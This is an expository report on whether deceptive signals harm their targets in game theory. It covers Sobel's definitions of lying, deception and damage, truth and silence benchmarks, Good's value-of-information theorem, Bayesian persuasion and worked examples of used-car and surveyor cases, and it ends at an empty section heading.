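# Does deception harm the target? The welfare effects of deceptive signals in strategic interactions

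## What is a deceptive signal?

A signal is something one party does or displays that another party can observe and learn from. Sentences, price tags, alarm calls, large poker bets and a snake's markings are all signals. A deceptive signal is, roughly, one that leaves the party relying on it with a worse picture of the world than it could have had. Economists study such signals in markets and negotiations, biologists study them in animals that mimic one another, and philosophers have argued since Augustine over what counts as a lie. Whether the deceived party ends up worse off is a separate question, even though the word "deceive" suggests injury in everyday speech. The answer depends on how one defines deception and which outcome one uses for comparison.

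### The sender and the target

Most of the formal work uses one small model, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in *Convention* (1969). One player, the *sender*, knows some fact, the *state*, that the other player does not, and chooses a *message*. The other player, the *target* (most papers say "receiver"), sees the message and chooses an *action*. Each player then gets a *payoff*, a number for how good the outcome is by that player's own preferences. The payoff depends on the state, the action, and sometimes the message. The players' interests may coincide, conflict, or partly overlap. The players don't need to have minds, and biologists apply the model to fireflies and even to bacteria, with reproductive success as the payoff and natural selection in place of choice.

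Suppose half the cars in a used-car market are sound and half are faulty, and only the owners know which kind they have. After paying the price, a buyer gains $3,000 from a sound car and loses $3,000 on a faulty one; if he walks away, he neither gains nor loses. Every owner wants to sell. All the owners of sound cars say "it's sound". Half the owners of faulty cars say the same, and the other half admit the fault because they can't bring themselves to lie.

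What should a buyer believe when he hears that a car is sound? Before any message his probability, or *prior*, is ½. *Bayes' rule* turns it into a *posterior*, the probability after the message. One takes the chance of hearing these words from the owner of a sound car, multiplies it by the prior, and divides by the total chance of hearing them from anybody:

P(sound | "it's sound") = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔

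Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 cars, 75 come with the claim, and 50 of those 75 are sound. Buying one of these 75 cars earns the buyer ⅔ × 3 − ⅓ × 3 = 1 on average, so he buys. If the owner admits a fault, the buyer doesn't buy.

This pattern of behaviour is an *equilibrium*, meaning that each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's and that the buyer's beliefs follow from the owners' strategy by Bayes' rule. Owners of sound cars sell, and so do unscrupulous owners of faulty cars, while scrupulous owners of faulty cars would rather lose the sale than lie. In equilibrium, the buyer has to be right about how owners behave in general, but he can still be wrong about the car in front of him. A target who knows the sender's strategy and discounts the claim accordingly is *informed*. A target who takes the claim at its accepted meaning, and so puts the probability of a sound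 car at 1, is *credulous*, and in this market his beliefs are out of equilibrium.

The words "it's sound" cost the unscrupulous owner nothing and don't bind him to anything. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. Other signals take resources or effort to produce, like the peacock's tail, or the years of education that a job applicant may invest in to show an employer her ability. This burden can keep a signal honest, because a sender who lacks the quality being signalled may find it too great. Cheap talk has no such safeguard, so its credibility depends on some overlap between the sender's and the target's interests. It also always allows a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender says the same thing in every state and the target ignores it.

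### Lying, deceiving, damaging

The unscrupulous owner lies to the buyer, misleads him and costs him money with a single sentence. Ordinary language hardly separates these, but *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines each separately, and one can easily occur without the others.

A *lie* is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. It doesn't matter how the audience takes the message or whether it is actually false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) discusses a story by Sartre in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes the man is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement was true. Defining a lie by the speaker's belief also fits how people use the word. Sobel cites an experiment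 in which the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories, varying whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features influenced people's judgments, but the four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement to be false.

A sender *deceives* the target when her message leaves his beliefs further from the truth than they would be after another message she could have sent. The message *damages* him when it leaves him with a lower payoff, in the true state, than another available message would have.

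A lie does not always deceive. Suppose referees always call their good students brilliant and their average students good, and everyone who reads the letters knows it. Every letter then contains a lie, but readers still learn the truth. Sobel calls such discounted exaggeration *puffery*. People can also deceive by saying something true. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her answer a *palter*, a truthful statement meant to create a false belief.

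People can also be harmed without being misled. In the dictator game, a standard laboratory set-up, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. Every dollar the first player keeps is a dollar the second goes without, but both know what is happening. Sobel does not call this damage. He reserves that word for harm that comes from the choice of message, since otherwise every selfish act would count. The used-car claim meets his definition because the buyer of a faulty car loses 3, but would have ended up at 0 if the seller had admitted the fault.

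### A puzzle about meaning

Lies depend on accepted meanings, which, on the usual account, come from use. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that signals with no initial connection to any state can acquire one through repeated interaction, so long as the interests of sender and target broadly align. For example, a child who hears "dog" whenever a dog is present soon learns the word.

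But this account may make deception impossible by definition. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, asks what a child should conclude from a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree the other 20%. The child could conclude that "dog" means dog and the speaker lies one time in five, or that it means "dog with probability 0.8, tree with probability 0.2", in which case the speaker has never said anything false. If meaning is only the pattern of use, it is hard to see how to reject the second reading.

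Fireflies show why it is hard to define deception only by whether a signal moves the target's probabilities the wrong way, ignoring what the signal means. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. In the essay's invented example, a male approaching a patch of forest gives probability ⅓ to a mate, ⅙ to a predator and ½ to nothing of interest. When the first predator copies the mating flash, males still read it as a sure sign of a mate, so the male's probability for a predator drops from ⅙ to 0 even though one is there. Any account would call this deception. Over the generations, males adapt to the mimicry, and the flash comes to rule out only the empty patch. The probabilities after a flash are then ⅔ for a mate and ⅓ for a predator, so a predator's flash doubles the probability that the male gives to the true state.

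Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the consequence and argue that the predator's signal at equilibrium is sneaky but not deceptive, because it is not misleading. They compare it to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. Turning over an empty cup raises the probability that the ball is under each of the other two, including the wrong one, but nobody would say that this misled the player.

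A signal can pass this test and still send the target the wrong way. A reader's comment beneath *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west, and meets a witness who knows where it is. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and point the right way, and the other third want to hinder and point the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker, who knows the proportions, raises his probability for north from ¼ to ⅓. Since north is the true state, the hostile witness has improved his information by this test. But the seeker's probability for south has risen from ¼ to ⅔, so he sets off directly away from the object.

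Sobel's way out is to drop the comparison with the prior and compare the message with the other messages the sender could have sent. Had the witness said "north", the seeker would have given north a probability of ⅔. The witness chose the message that left it at ⅓, and that makes it deception. The used-car market comes out the same way. The claim "it's sound" leaves the buyer giving probability ⅓ to a fault, where an admission would have taken it to 1. So a buyer can know precisely how owners behave as a group, and an individual owner can still deceive him about an individual car. (Sobel's exact condition, which also covers more than two states, treats the deceptive belief as a mixture of the better belief and one that rules out the truth.)

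Sobel prefers this comparison for two reasons. If the prior were the standard, a message could count as deceptive even when the target ignores all messages, which is impossible under his definition. A sender out of equilibrium would also sometimes have no way to avoid deceiving, whereas under his definition a sender with a finite list of messages always has at least one that doesn't deceive.

The definition is broad, and some of the cases it covers are open to dispute. Telling part of the truth counts as deceptive whenever the sender could credibly have told all of it, even if the partial truth leaves the target better informed. Silence can also count. Fallis and Lewis would call much of this keeping someone in the dark, and they and most of the philosophers they cite think deception requires more than that. Their view is probably closer to ordinary usage.

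Under Sobel's definition, whether a signal is deceptive also depends on what else the sender could have done. In the adapted firefly example, imitating a mate is deceptive if the predator could instead give a flash that males recognise as a predator's. But if its only alternative is to stay dark, and males take darkness to mean an empty patch, then no available signal would bring the male closer to the truth, and the mimicry is not deceptive. This seems odd, because the predator has still lured the male to its death.

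It also matters how the states are divided. If "faulty car, unscrupulous owner" is a state in its own right, with a prior of ¼, then the claim "it's sound" raises its probability to ⅓, while an admission would lower it to 0. This brings back the puzzle, because the false claim is now more informative than the admission. The sensible reply is that a state should describe what the target's payoff depends on, which for the buyer is the condition of the car and not the character of the seller.

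Sobel assumes that the players share a language and doesn't try to explain where accepted meanings come from. The essay reports a proposal by Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett to fix a signal's meaning by looking only at situations in which sender and target want the same thing. The mating flash then means "a mate is here", because that is what it conveys between fireflies that both want to mate, and a predator that uses it is signaling something false.

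### Definitions with harm built in

Other writers include the sender's gain or the target's loss in the definition of deception. Skyrms includes both. In a passage from *Signals* (2010) that Fallis and Lewis quote, he applies the word to systematic misinformation that "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". He measures the target's loss against the payoff the target would have had if he had known the state. Elsewhere in the book, Skyrms says he did not think including the target's loss mattered much. That may be right for his purposes, but it matters when asking whether deception harms the target, because a definition that requires a loss makes all deception harmful by that measure.

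According to Fallis and Lewis, the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in their 2005 book on animal communication, define deception as requiring that the sender benefit from the misleading signal, but not that the target lose by it. Fallis and Lewis agree that a loss should not be required, for two reasons. First, requiring one would exclude deception for the target's own good, such as a white lie that spares someone embarrassment. Second, the target's loss does not help explain why a misleading signal keeps recurring instead of being a one-off accident. The sender's benefit explains this, since selection or learning reinforces signals that benefit the sender.

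Philosophers have mostly focused on intention. James Edwin Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Some of the amendments he discusses extend this to maintaining a false belief or preventing a true one. The widest, from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, drops intention and includes merely allowing someone to go without a true belief. None of these definitions includes harm. If a husband thinks his wife's new dress is ugly but tells her it looks good, and she believes him, he has deceived her under the traditional definition, even when his answer makes her happy.

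The US Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on the subject, FTC (1983), defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, that is, likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The reasonableness requirement excludes misunderstandings such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also generally excludes obvious puffery, because ordinary consumers don't take it seriously, although the agency did object when a company that had made other grossly exaggerated claims called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". The FTC's definition is narrower than Sobel's on omissions, since it does not treat every omission as deceptive, even where the missing information would have benefited consumers. FTC (2016) restates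 the test and again explains materiality as a likely effect on the consumer's conduct or decisions.

The third condition brings in harm. The 1983 statement describes injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept", because consumers are injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception. This is a convenient rule for enforcement and usually right, but it doesn't hold in general. If a salesman tricks a customer into a cheaper and better phone contract, the customer has also chosen differently but is better off. A changed choice shows that the message mattered, but we need to look at the payoffs to see whether it helped or harmed. Sobel finds it sensible for a consumer protection agency to include harm in its test, and notes that his own term *damage* covers all three of the agency's conditions. He keeps *deception* for the effect on beliefs.

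This report adopts that division. Under Skyrms's definition, a signal is deceptive only if it harms its target, so the claim that deception harms the target would be true by definition, and no theorem or experiment could produce a counterexample. Here, *deception* therefore means, as it does for Sobel, sending a message that leaves the target's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. Whether the message also harms the target is a separate question, to be settled by proof and measurement.

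## Harmed compared with what?

A message harmed someone if he would have done better otherwise. "Otherwise" could mean, for instance, that the sender told the truth or that nobody said anything. A small example shows that whether the message did any harm can depend on which alternative we compare it with.

A buyer is considering a product that is good with probability 0.3. If he buys it, he gains 1 when it is good and loses 1 when it is bad. If he doesn't buy, he gets 0. These payoffs account for the price, which is fixed. The seller knows whether her product is good, but she wants a sale either way.

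### Truth and silence

If every seller revealed the quality of her product, the buyer would buy only the good ones. His average payoff would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30. This is the *truth benchmark*, the payoff the target would get if the sender revealed the state.

If sellers couldn't communicate, the buyer would have to rely on his prior alone. Buying would earn him 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.40 on average, so he wouldn't buy and would get 0. This is the *silence benchmark*, the target's payoff with no signal.

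Silence here means that no seller can speak. If one seller keeps quiet in a market where others talk, buyers may well take her silence as a bad sign. Sobel notes that a target's beliefs after a silent message will not, in general, equal his prior.

### Credulous and informed buyers

Suppose every seller says "good" whatever she is selling, and the buyer is credulous. He buys everything, so his average payoff is −0.40. That is 0.70 below the truth benchmark and 0.40 below silence, so he would have done better with his ears plugged. (How often real people behave like this is a matter for experiments.)

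Now suppose that 80% of sellers are honest and the rest say "good" about everything. The buyer is informed, so he knows these proportions, but he can't tell which sellers are honest. He hears "good" about every good product (0.30 of the total) and one fifth of the bad ones (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of the total). A product described as "good" is therefore good with probability 0.30 / 0.44, or about 0.68. That is more than one half, so he buys, and his average payoff is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16.

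Whether deception has harmed this buyer depends on the comparison. He gets 0.14 less than he would if all sellers told the truth, but 0.16 more than he would if none of them could speak.

The result depends on how many sellers are honest. If the honest share is h, buying whenever he hears "good" earns the buyer

0.3 − 0.7 × (1 − h)

on average, which falls to zero when h is 4/7, or about 57%. If fewer sellers than that are honest, a product that a seller calls good is more likely bad than good, and the informed buyer stops buying. With half the sellers honest, for example, the probability after hearing "good" is 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46.

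Once he stops, no seller tricks him into buying anything, yet he loses the full 0.30 compared with the truth benchmark. A regulator who counted only tricked customers would miss this loss. When more than 4/7 of sellers are honest, the loss comes from bad products that he buys. Below 4/7, it comes from good products that he doesn't buy, and their sellers lose sales too.

Sobel's concept of damage also misses this loss, because it applies to one message at a time, and the harm comes from the general level of dishonesty, which no single message controls. The buyer now walks away whatever he hears, so no seller could have improved his payoff by saying something else. The owner of a good product would like to tell him the truth, but he wouldn't believe her enough to buy. A dishonest seller's "good" still deceives him by Sobel's definition, but it doesn't damage him.

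The example also shows that knowing how often sellers lie helps the buyer only if it would make him refuse to buy. With 80% of sellers honest, a credulous buyer does as well as an informed one, because both buy when they hear "good". Their choices differ only when fewer than 4/7 of sellers are honest, because the informed buyer then stops buying and the credulous one doesn't. With half the sellers honest, the credulous buyer loses 0.05 on average.

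### A seller who can commit

So far each seller has decided what to say after learning what she has to sell. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses a reporting rule in advance. The target sees the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it later. Their opening example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants a just verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

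His best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge knows this, and knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, but still convicts 60% of all defendants. The prosecutor picks an investigation that errs in his favour, but he reports the result truthfully.

The same numbers apply to the product. A seller who can commit recommends every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones. Since 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, half of the products she recommends are good. The buyer is then indifferent between buying and not buying, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent target does what the sender prefers. He therefore buys whenever she recommends, which is 60% of the time, and his average payoff is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.

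She can't sell to an informed buyer more than 60% of the time. His posteriors have to average to his prior of 0.3, and he buys only when his posterior is at least 0.5. If he buys with frequency q, then q × 0.5 can't exceed 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6.

Commitment matters because a seller with a bad product would always rather recommend it. If she were free to do so, the buyer would expect it and ignore her, and she would sell nothing. Committing raises her sales from nothing to 60%, while the buyer gets 0 either way, so all of the gain from communication goes to her. Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same conclusion about a firm that designs a product trial, where the best design lets the firm "extract all the consumer surplus".

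Some real senders are bound in roughly this way. A school may choose a coarse grading policy before it knows how its students will do, and major medical journals will consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Where the sender can't commit, the model still gives an upper limit on what she can gain from communication.

The table collects the results.

| Case | What the buyer does | Average payoff | Against truth | Against silence |
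| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers reveal the quality | Buys good products only | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| No signal | Never buys | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Credulous buyer, all sellers say "good" | Buys everything | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Informed buyer, 80% of sellers honest | Buys on hearing "good" | 0.16 | −0.14 | +0.16 |
| Informed buyer, under 4/7 of sellers honest | Never buys | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
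| Informed buyer, seller commits to 3/7 | Buys what she recommends | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |

### Why an informed target can't do worse than under silence

Only the credulous buyer does worse than he would under silence, and this result does not depend on the particular numbers. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the average payoff of a decision-maker who makes the best use of it.

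The proof is short. Take the action that is best with no information. After receiving a signal, the decision-maker could still take this action whatever the signal was, and his average payoff would be the same as under silence. What he actually does is take the action that is best given the message he has received. After each message, this is at least as good as the action he would have taken under silence. So it is also at least as good on average. With m for the message, a for the action and U for the payoff:

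Σₘ P(m) × maxₐ E[U(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ Σₘ P(m) × E[U(a) | m] = maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the average payoff with the signal, and the right side is the average payoff under silence. When 80% of sellers are honest, the buyer hears "good" 44% of the time and expects about 0.36 from buying. Otherwise he hears "bad", walks away and gets 0. The left side is therefore 0.44 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16, and the right side is 0. The two sides are equal if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every message. Walking away is such an action when fewer than 4/7 of sellers are honest, and also when the seller commits to 3/7.

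In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof by comparing it to tax policy. A government that can set a separate tax regime for each state in the country will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must impose a single regime on all of them, because it can still choose the same regime everywhere. They apply the theorem to a bet on a horse with the same payoffs as the product (+1, −1, and 0 for not betting) and a tipster who offers a free forecast. The bettor only needs an opinion about how reliable the tipster is, so that he can ignore a tip that isn't worth following. The tipster doesn't have to be reliable.

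Others proved this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an independent proof in L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, also left a proof among his papers. The proof appeared in print as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

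David Blackwell proved a broader result in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbled copy of another if someone could produce it by adding random noise to the other, without looking at the state again. A decision-maker who makes the best use of whichever signal he gets never does better with the garbled copy. Dishonest sellers garble the truth in this way when they turn some of the "bad" messages into "good" ones. So whatever the informed buyer's payoffs are, his average payoff lies between what he would get from silent sellers and what he would get from truthful ones, and making more sellers dishonest never raises it.

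A target who knows the sender's strategy therefore does no worse on average than at the silence benchmark, where nobody sends him anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note at the end of their paper that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, those people may not be fully rational. But the benchmark can be low. In the product market it is 0, and a seller who can commit leaves the buyer with an average payoff of exactly 0.

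### What the theorem assumes

Each of the following assumptions can fail, and a target can then lose by listening.

- The signal costs nothing to receive and doesn't change what the outcomes are worth. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of a reader who learns the villain's identity before choosing a crime novel and so loses the suspense.
- The target's probabilities are correct, including those about the sender. Good's proof concerns the payoff that the decision-maker expects by his own lights. If the buyer thinks 80% of sellers are honest when only 30% are, he expects 0.16 and gets 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.7 = −0.19.
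- The target updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on how the theorem fails for people who take signals at face value, forget things or indulge in wishful thinking.
- The target can tell exactly which message he has received. Ahmed and Salow dispute this for inexact observations, such as a glance at a clock face without markings.
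- The target's access to the signal doesn't alter the state, the options or anyone else's behaviour. In markets this often fails, because prices and competitors respond to what buyers know.

Some of these conditions are stricter than necessary. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to decision-makers who learn nothing for certain and only shift their probabilities. The requirement that the target hold correct beliefs about the sender matters more. Equilibrium includes such beliefs by definition, and Kamenica (2019) limits Bayesian persuasion to people who understand how the information is generated. Outside equilibrium, this requirement is the first to doubt. Someone who meets a new kind of fraud may reason correctly from what he knows about older kinds and still end up below the floor.

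### Harm on average and harm in the state

The theorem concerns averages, which can hide losses on individual purchases. Of 100 products in the market with 80% honest sellers, the buyer hears "good" about 44 and buys them all. He gains 1 on each of the 30 good products and loses 1 on each of the 14 bad ones, for a net gain of 16. On each bad product, he would have got 0 if the seller had admitted the fault, or under silence. So he gains on average compared with silence, but by either benchmark he loses 1 each time a seller passes off a bad product as good.

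In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) describes his approach as "interim, not ex ante", meaning that he judges a message given the state the sender knows, not by how the target fares across all states. Both kinds of judgment can be right about the same market. Sobel illustrates this in *Lying and Deception in Games* with a standard model of cheap talk in which the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than is best for the target, as when an adviser on commission would like her client to invest a little more than he should.

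In equilibrium the adviser can convey only rough categories, such as "invest a little" and "invest a lot". When the client's best investment is just above the boundary between the two, she says "a lot", although "a little" would have served him better. The client knows this will sometimes happen, but his only remedy is to ignore her, which would leave him worse off on average. He therefore prefers this equilibrium, even though her advice sometimes harms him.

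In the product market, the buyer gains overall from listening to sellers, but their deception only harms him. His 0.16 is the 0.30 he gains from good products that sellers described truthfully, minus the 0.14 he loses on bad products that they misdescribed. He would do better still if there were no liars among the sellers.

Whether the average or the individual case matters more depends partly on who bears the losses. If one person buys all 44 products, his gains on 30 of them outweigh his losses on the other 14. If 44 people buy one product each, 14 of them lose, and the gains of the other 30 do not compensate them. Averages are a reasonable guide for someone who shops every week, but a poor one for someone who buys one house in his life or has one operation.

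### The prior or another message?

For beliefs, the counterpart of the silence benchmark is the target's prior. One could call a message deceptive if it leaves the target further from the truth than he was before, and damaging if it leaves him with less than he would have earned by acting on his prior. Sobel instead compares a message with the sender's other options, and objects that under the prior benchmark a sender could count as deceptive even if the target ignored her or she had no way to avoid it.

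Both problems can arise at once when a buyer's beliefs are badly formed. Suppose he distrusts sellers so much that the probability he assigns to a good product drops from 0.3 to 0.2 whenever a seller speaks, whatever she says. The owner of a good product tells him the truth. Judged by the prior, she has deceived him, and any other message would have deceived him too. Under Sobel's definition she hasn't, because every message leaves him with the same belief. This can't happen with an informed buyer, whose posteriors average out to his prior, but deception often involves people whose beliefs are mistaken.

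Sobel thinks the difference matters in practice when a seller discloses only part of what she knows. Suppose products are good with probability 0.6, which is high enough for the buyer to buy without further information. A seller with a bad product mentions a minor complaint from an earlier customer, and the buyer lowers his probability that the product is good to 0.55. He still buys, and he loses 1. Compared with his prior, she has brought him closer to the truth and left him no worse off. But he would have avoided the loss if she had admitted that the product was bad, and by that standard she has both deceived and damaged him.

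Sobel discusses a real campaign in which Kellogg advertised that children who ate its Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The claim was based on a study, but the FTC objected that it was misleading, though not literally false, because half the children in the study showed no improvement. Compared with a full account of the study, the advertisement clearly gave parents an exaggerated idea of the benefit. It is harder to say whether it left them worse informed than no advertisement would have, because some may have known nothing about breakfast and attention beforehand.

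The prior still has some advantages as a benchmark. It distinguishes between taking something from the target and failing to give him something. By the truth benchmark, a stranger who knows that the product is good and walks past silently leaves the buyer worse off by 1, but few people would say that she harmed him unless she owed him the information. Sobel's comparison also requires a list of the available messages and a judgment about how the target would have responded to each, and in a real dispute both may be guesswork. When someone is deciding whether to listen to a source, the prior is the right benchmark, because his actual alternative is to hear nothing and act on what he already believes.

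As a baseline for judging deception, however, the prior has a serious weakness when the target is already inclined to do what the sender wants. Suppose instead that products are good with probability 0.7. Under silence the buyer buys everything and gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. If all sellers say "good" and he believes them, he still buys everything and gets 0.40. The lies leave him no worse off than silence, although three in ten of the products he buys are bad and their sellers know it. The truth would have earned him 0.70. Measured against silence, a lie that encourages a mistake the target was about to make anyway never counts as harmful, and dishonest sellers have good reason to prefer such targets.

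## When must a deceptive message lower the target's payoff?

Sobel compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, and proves when a message that moves the target's beliefs further from the truth must also lower the target's payoff. With only two states, such a message never helps the target, and it harms him whenever it changes what he does. With three or more states, a message can deceive the target and also save him from a serious mistake.

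The results assume that the target does the best he can given his beliefs. Those beliefs need not be correct, so most of the results also hold out of equilibrium. His payoff depends only on the state and his own action. This leaves out the hurt of discovering a lie and anything else the sender might do to him, such as taking his money.

### Two ways to be further from the truth

A farmer's field has water, oil or nothing under it. A surveyor knows which, but her report form has only two boxes, "something there" and "inconclusive", and she earns the same fee whichever she ticks. Of fields like this one, 32% have water, 48% have oil and 20% have nothing. Surveyors always tick "inconclusive" for an empty field. When there is water or oil, they are overcautious and tick "inconclusive" three times in four, and "something there" otherwise. The farmer knows all this except what is under his own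 field, and Bayes' rule gives him the following probabilities.

| Box ticked | Water | Oil | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Something there" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| "Inconclusive" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Suppose the field has water and the surveyor ticks "inconclusive". Call the message she sends m and the alternative n. Sobel defines m as *deceptive* if the beliefs after m are a mixture of the beliefs after n and some beliefs, ρ, that give the true state probability zero:

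beliefs after m = p × (beliefs after n) + (1 − p) × ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1

The beliefs after n must give the true state some probability, since otherwise the sender could not have brought the target nearer to it. In the farmer's case, "inconclusive" is deceptive, as shown by setting p to 0.75 and ρ to certainty that the field is empty: 0.75 × (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.3, 0.45, 0.25).

An equivalent test, Sobel's Proposition 2, is often easier to use. It takes the ratio of each state's probability after m to its probability after n. If the two sets of beliefs differ and no state has a smaller ratio than the true one, m is deceptive. Here the ratio is 0.75 for both water and oil, while the probability of "nothing" is zero after n and positive after m. The odds of water against oil are therefore the same after both messages, but the odds of water against "nothing" are worse after m.

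A message is *strongly deceptive* if the beliefs after n lie on the straight line between the beliefs after m and certainty of the truth:

beliefs after n = (1 − q) × (beliefs after m) + q × (certainty of the true state), with 0 < q ≤ 1

Going from m to n then means raising the probability of the truth and lowering the probabilities of the wrong states by the same proportion, so their odds against each other stay the same. "Inconclusive" fails this condition. It gives oil a probability of 0.45 and nothing a probability of 0.25, and "something there" lowers the second probability to zero. The only q that brings 0.25 down to zero is 1, which would make the farmer certain of water.

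A triangle shows the difference. Its corners represent certainty of water, of oil and of nothing, and each point in it represents a set of beliefs, closer to a corner the more probable that state is. The beliefs after n are a point in this triangle. Lines from that point to the two wrong corners, oil and nothing, form a smaller triangle with the side joining those corners, and any beliefs inside it are deceptive compared with n. Only beliefs on the line from the water corner through the point, and beyond the point, are strongly deceptive. In the farmer's case, "something there" puts him on the side between water and oil, and "inconclusive" moves him a quarter of the way from there towards the corner for nothing, well off the line.

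With three or more states, strong deception therefore looks like a coincidence, and Sobel calls it unusual. But it is not unusual in two common situations. The first is when there are only two states. The triangle then shrinks to a line, and the same messages are deceptive under both definitions. The second is when the target would have believed the whole truth if told it. Then q can be 1, so every message that leaves him in any doubt is strongly deceptive. If the form had included a box marked "water" that farmers trusted, ticking either of the other boxes would have been strongly deceptive.

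### A deception that helps

The farmer can drill for oil, graze sheep or sink a well.

| Action | Payoff if water | If oil | If nothing | Expected after "something there" | Expected after "inconclusive" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drill for oil | −10 | 10 | −10 | 2 | −1 |
| Graze sheep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sink a well | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If the surveyor ticks "something there", the target drills, finds water and loses 10. If she ticks "inconclusive", he grazes sheep and gets 1. The deceptive message, "inconclusive", therefore leaves him 11 better off.

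"Something there" damages the target in Sobel's sense, because the other box would have left him with a higher payoff. But it isn't deceptive, because it only rules out a state that doesn't hold. A form with two boxes is therefore enough to produce either deception or damage without the other.

The farmer reasons correctly in both cases. Ticking "inconclusive" lowered the probability he gave to the truth, but it also lowered the probability he gave to oil, and his belief in oil was about to lose him 10.

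He was also lucky that the field had water. If it had had oil, the same tick would still have been deceptive, but it would have lowered his payoff by 9, because he would have grazed sheep and got 1 instead of drilling and getting 10. Among fields with something under them, 40% have water and 60% have oil. Ticking "inconclusive" instead of "something there" therefore changes his average payoff over those fields by 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 9 = −1. The deception helps him in this field, but a farmer with many fields would want surveyors to stop doing it.

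### Why strong deception can't help

By Sobel's Proposition 7, a strongly deceptive message m lowers the target's payoff, whatever his preferences, if it changes his action. This condition requires that no action that is best for him after m is also best after the alternative message n. Sobel calls a strongly deceptive message that meets this condition *influentially deceptive*.

The proof uses his Lemma 2 and needs only two comparisons. Let a be the action the target takes after m, and b the action the target would take after n. Let V be an action's expected payoff given the beliefs after m, and U its payoff in the true state.

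After m he prefers a, or is indifferent:

V(a) ≥ V(b)

The beliefs after n are the beliefs after m with extra weight q on the truth, and there he prefers b, or is indifferent:

(1 − q) V(b) + q U(b) ≥ (1 − q) V(a) + q U(a)

Rearranging the second line and then using the first gives

q [U(b) − U(a)] ≥ (1 − q) [V(a) − V(b)] ≥ 0

Since q is positive, b's payoff in the true state is at least as high as a's. If a is no longer a best action after n, the second comparison is strict, so b's payoff is higher.

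Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it uses someone's choices between two actions to compare them. The two sets of beliefs differ only in that one puts more weight on the truth. If that extra weight makes the target switch to b, then b must be the better action when the truth holds. The argument does not depend on how large the payoffs are, how many actions there are, or whether the target's beliefs are accurate.

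Lemma 2 itself is slightly more general. As beliefs move in a straight line towards certainty of the truth, the target's payoff in the true state never falls, though it may stay the same for part of the way. At "something there", the farmer gives water a probability of 0.40. As that probability rises towards 1, he goes on drilling until it reaches 10/23, about 0.43, and then sinks a well. In a field with water, his payoff is −10 before that point and 3 after it. A strongly deceptive message that took him from 0.42 to 0.40 would leave his payoff unchanged, but one that took him from 0.50 to 0.40 would lower it by 13.

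The used-car market from the opening section has only two states, so the proposition covers every false "it's sound" that changes the buyer's decision.

Conversely, if the beliefs after n are off the line between the beliefs after m and the truth, some possible target does worse after n than after m. Sobel's Lemma 3 proves this with a target who has a single gamble to take or leave. (The printed lemma has its inequality reversed, but the proof establishes the right direction.) Drilling would be such a gamble if the farmer's only alternative were to leave the field alone for a payoff of 0. He would still drill after "something there" and stay out after "inconclusive". So if we know nothing about the target's preferences, strong deception is the only kind we can be certain does not help him.

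### One right action for each state

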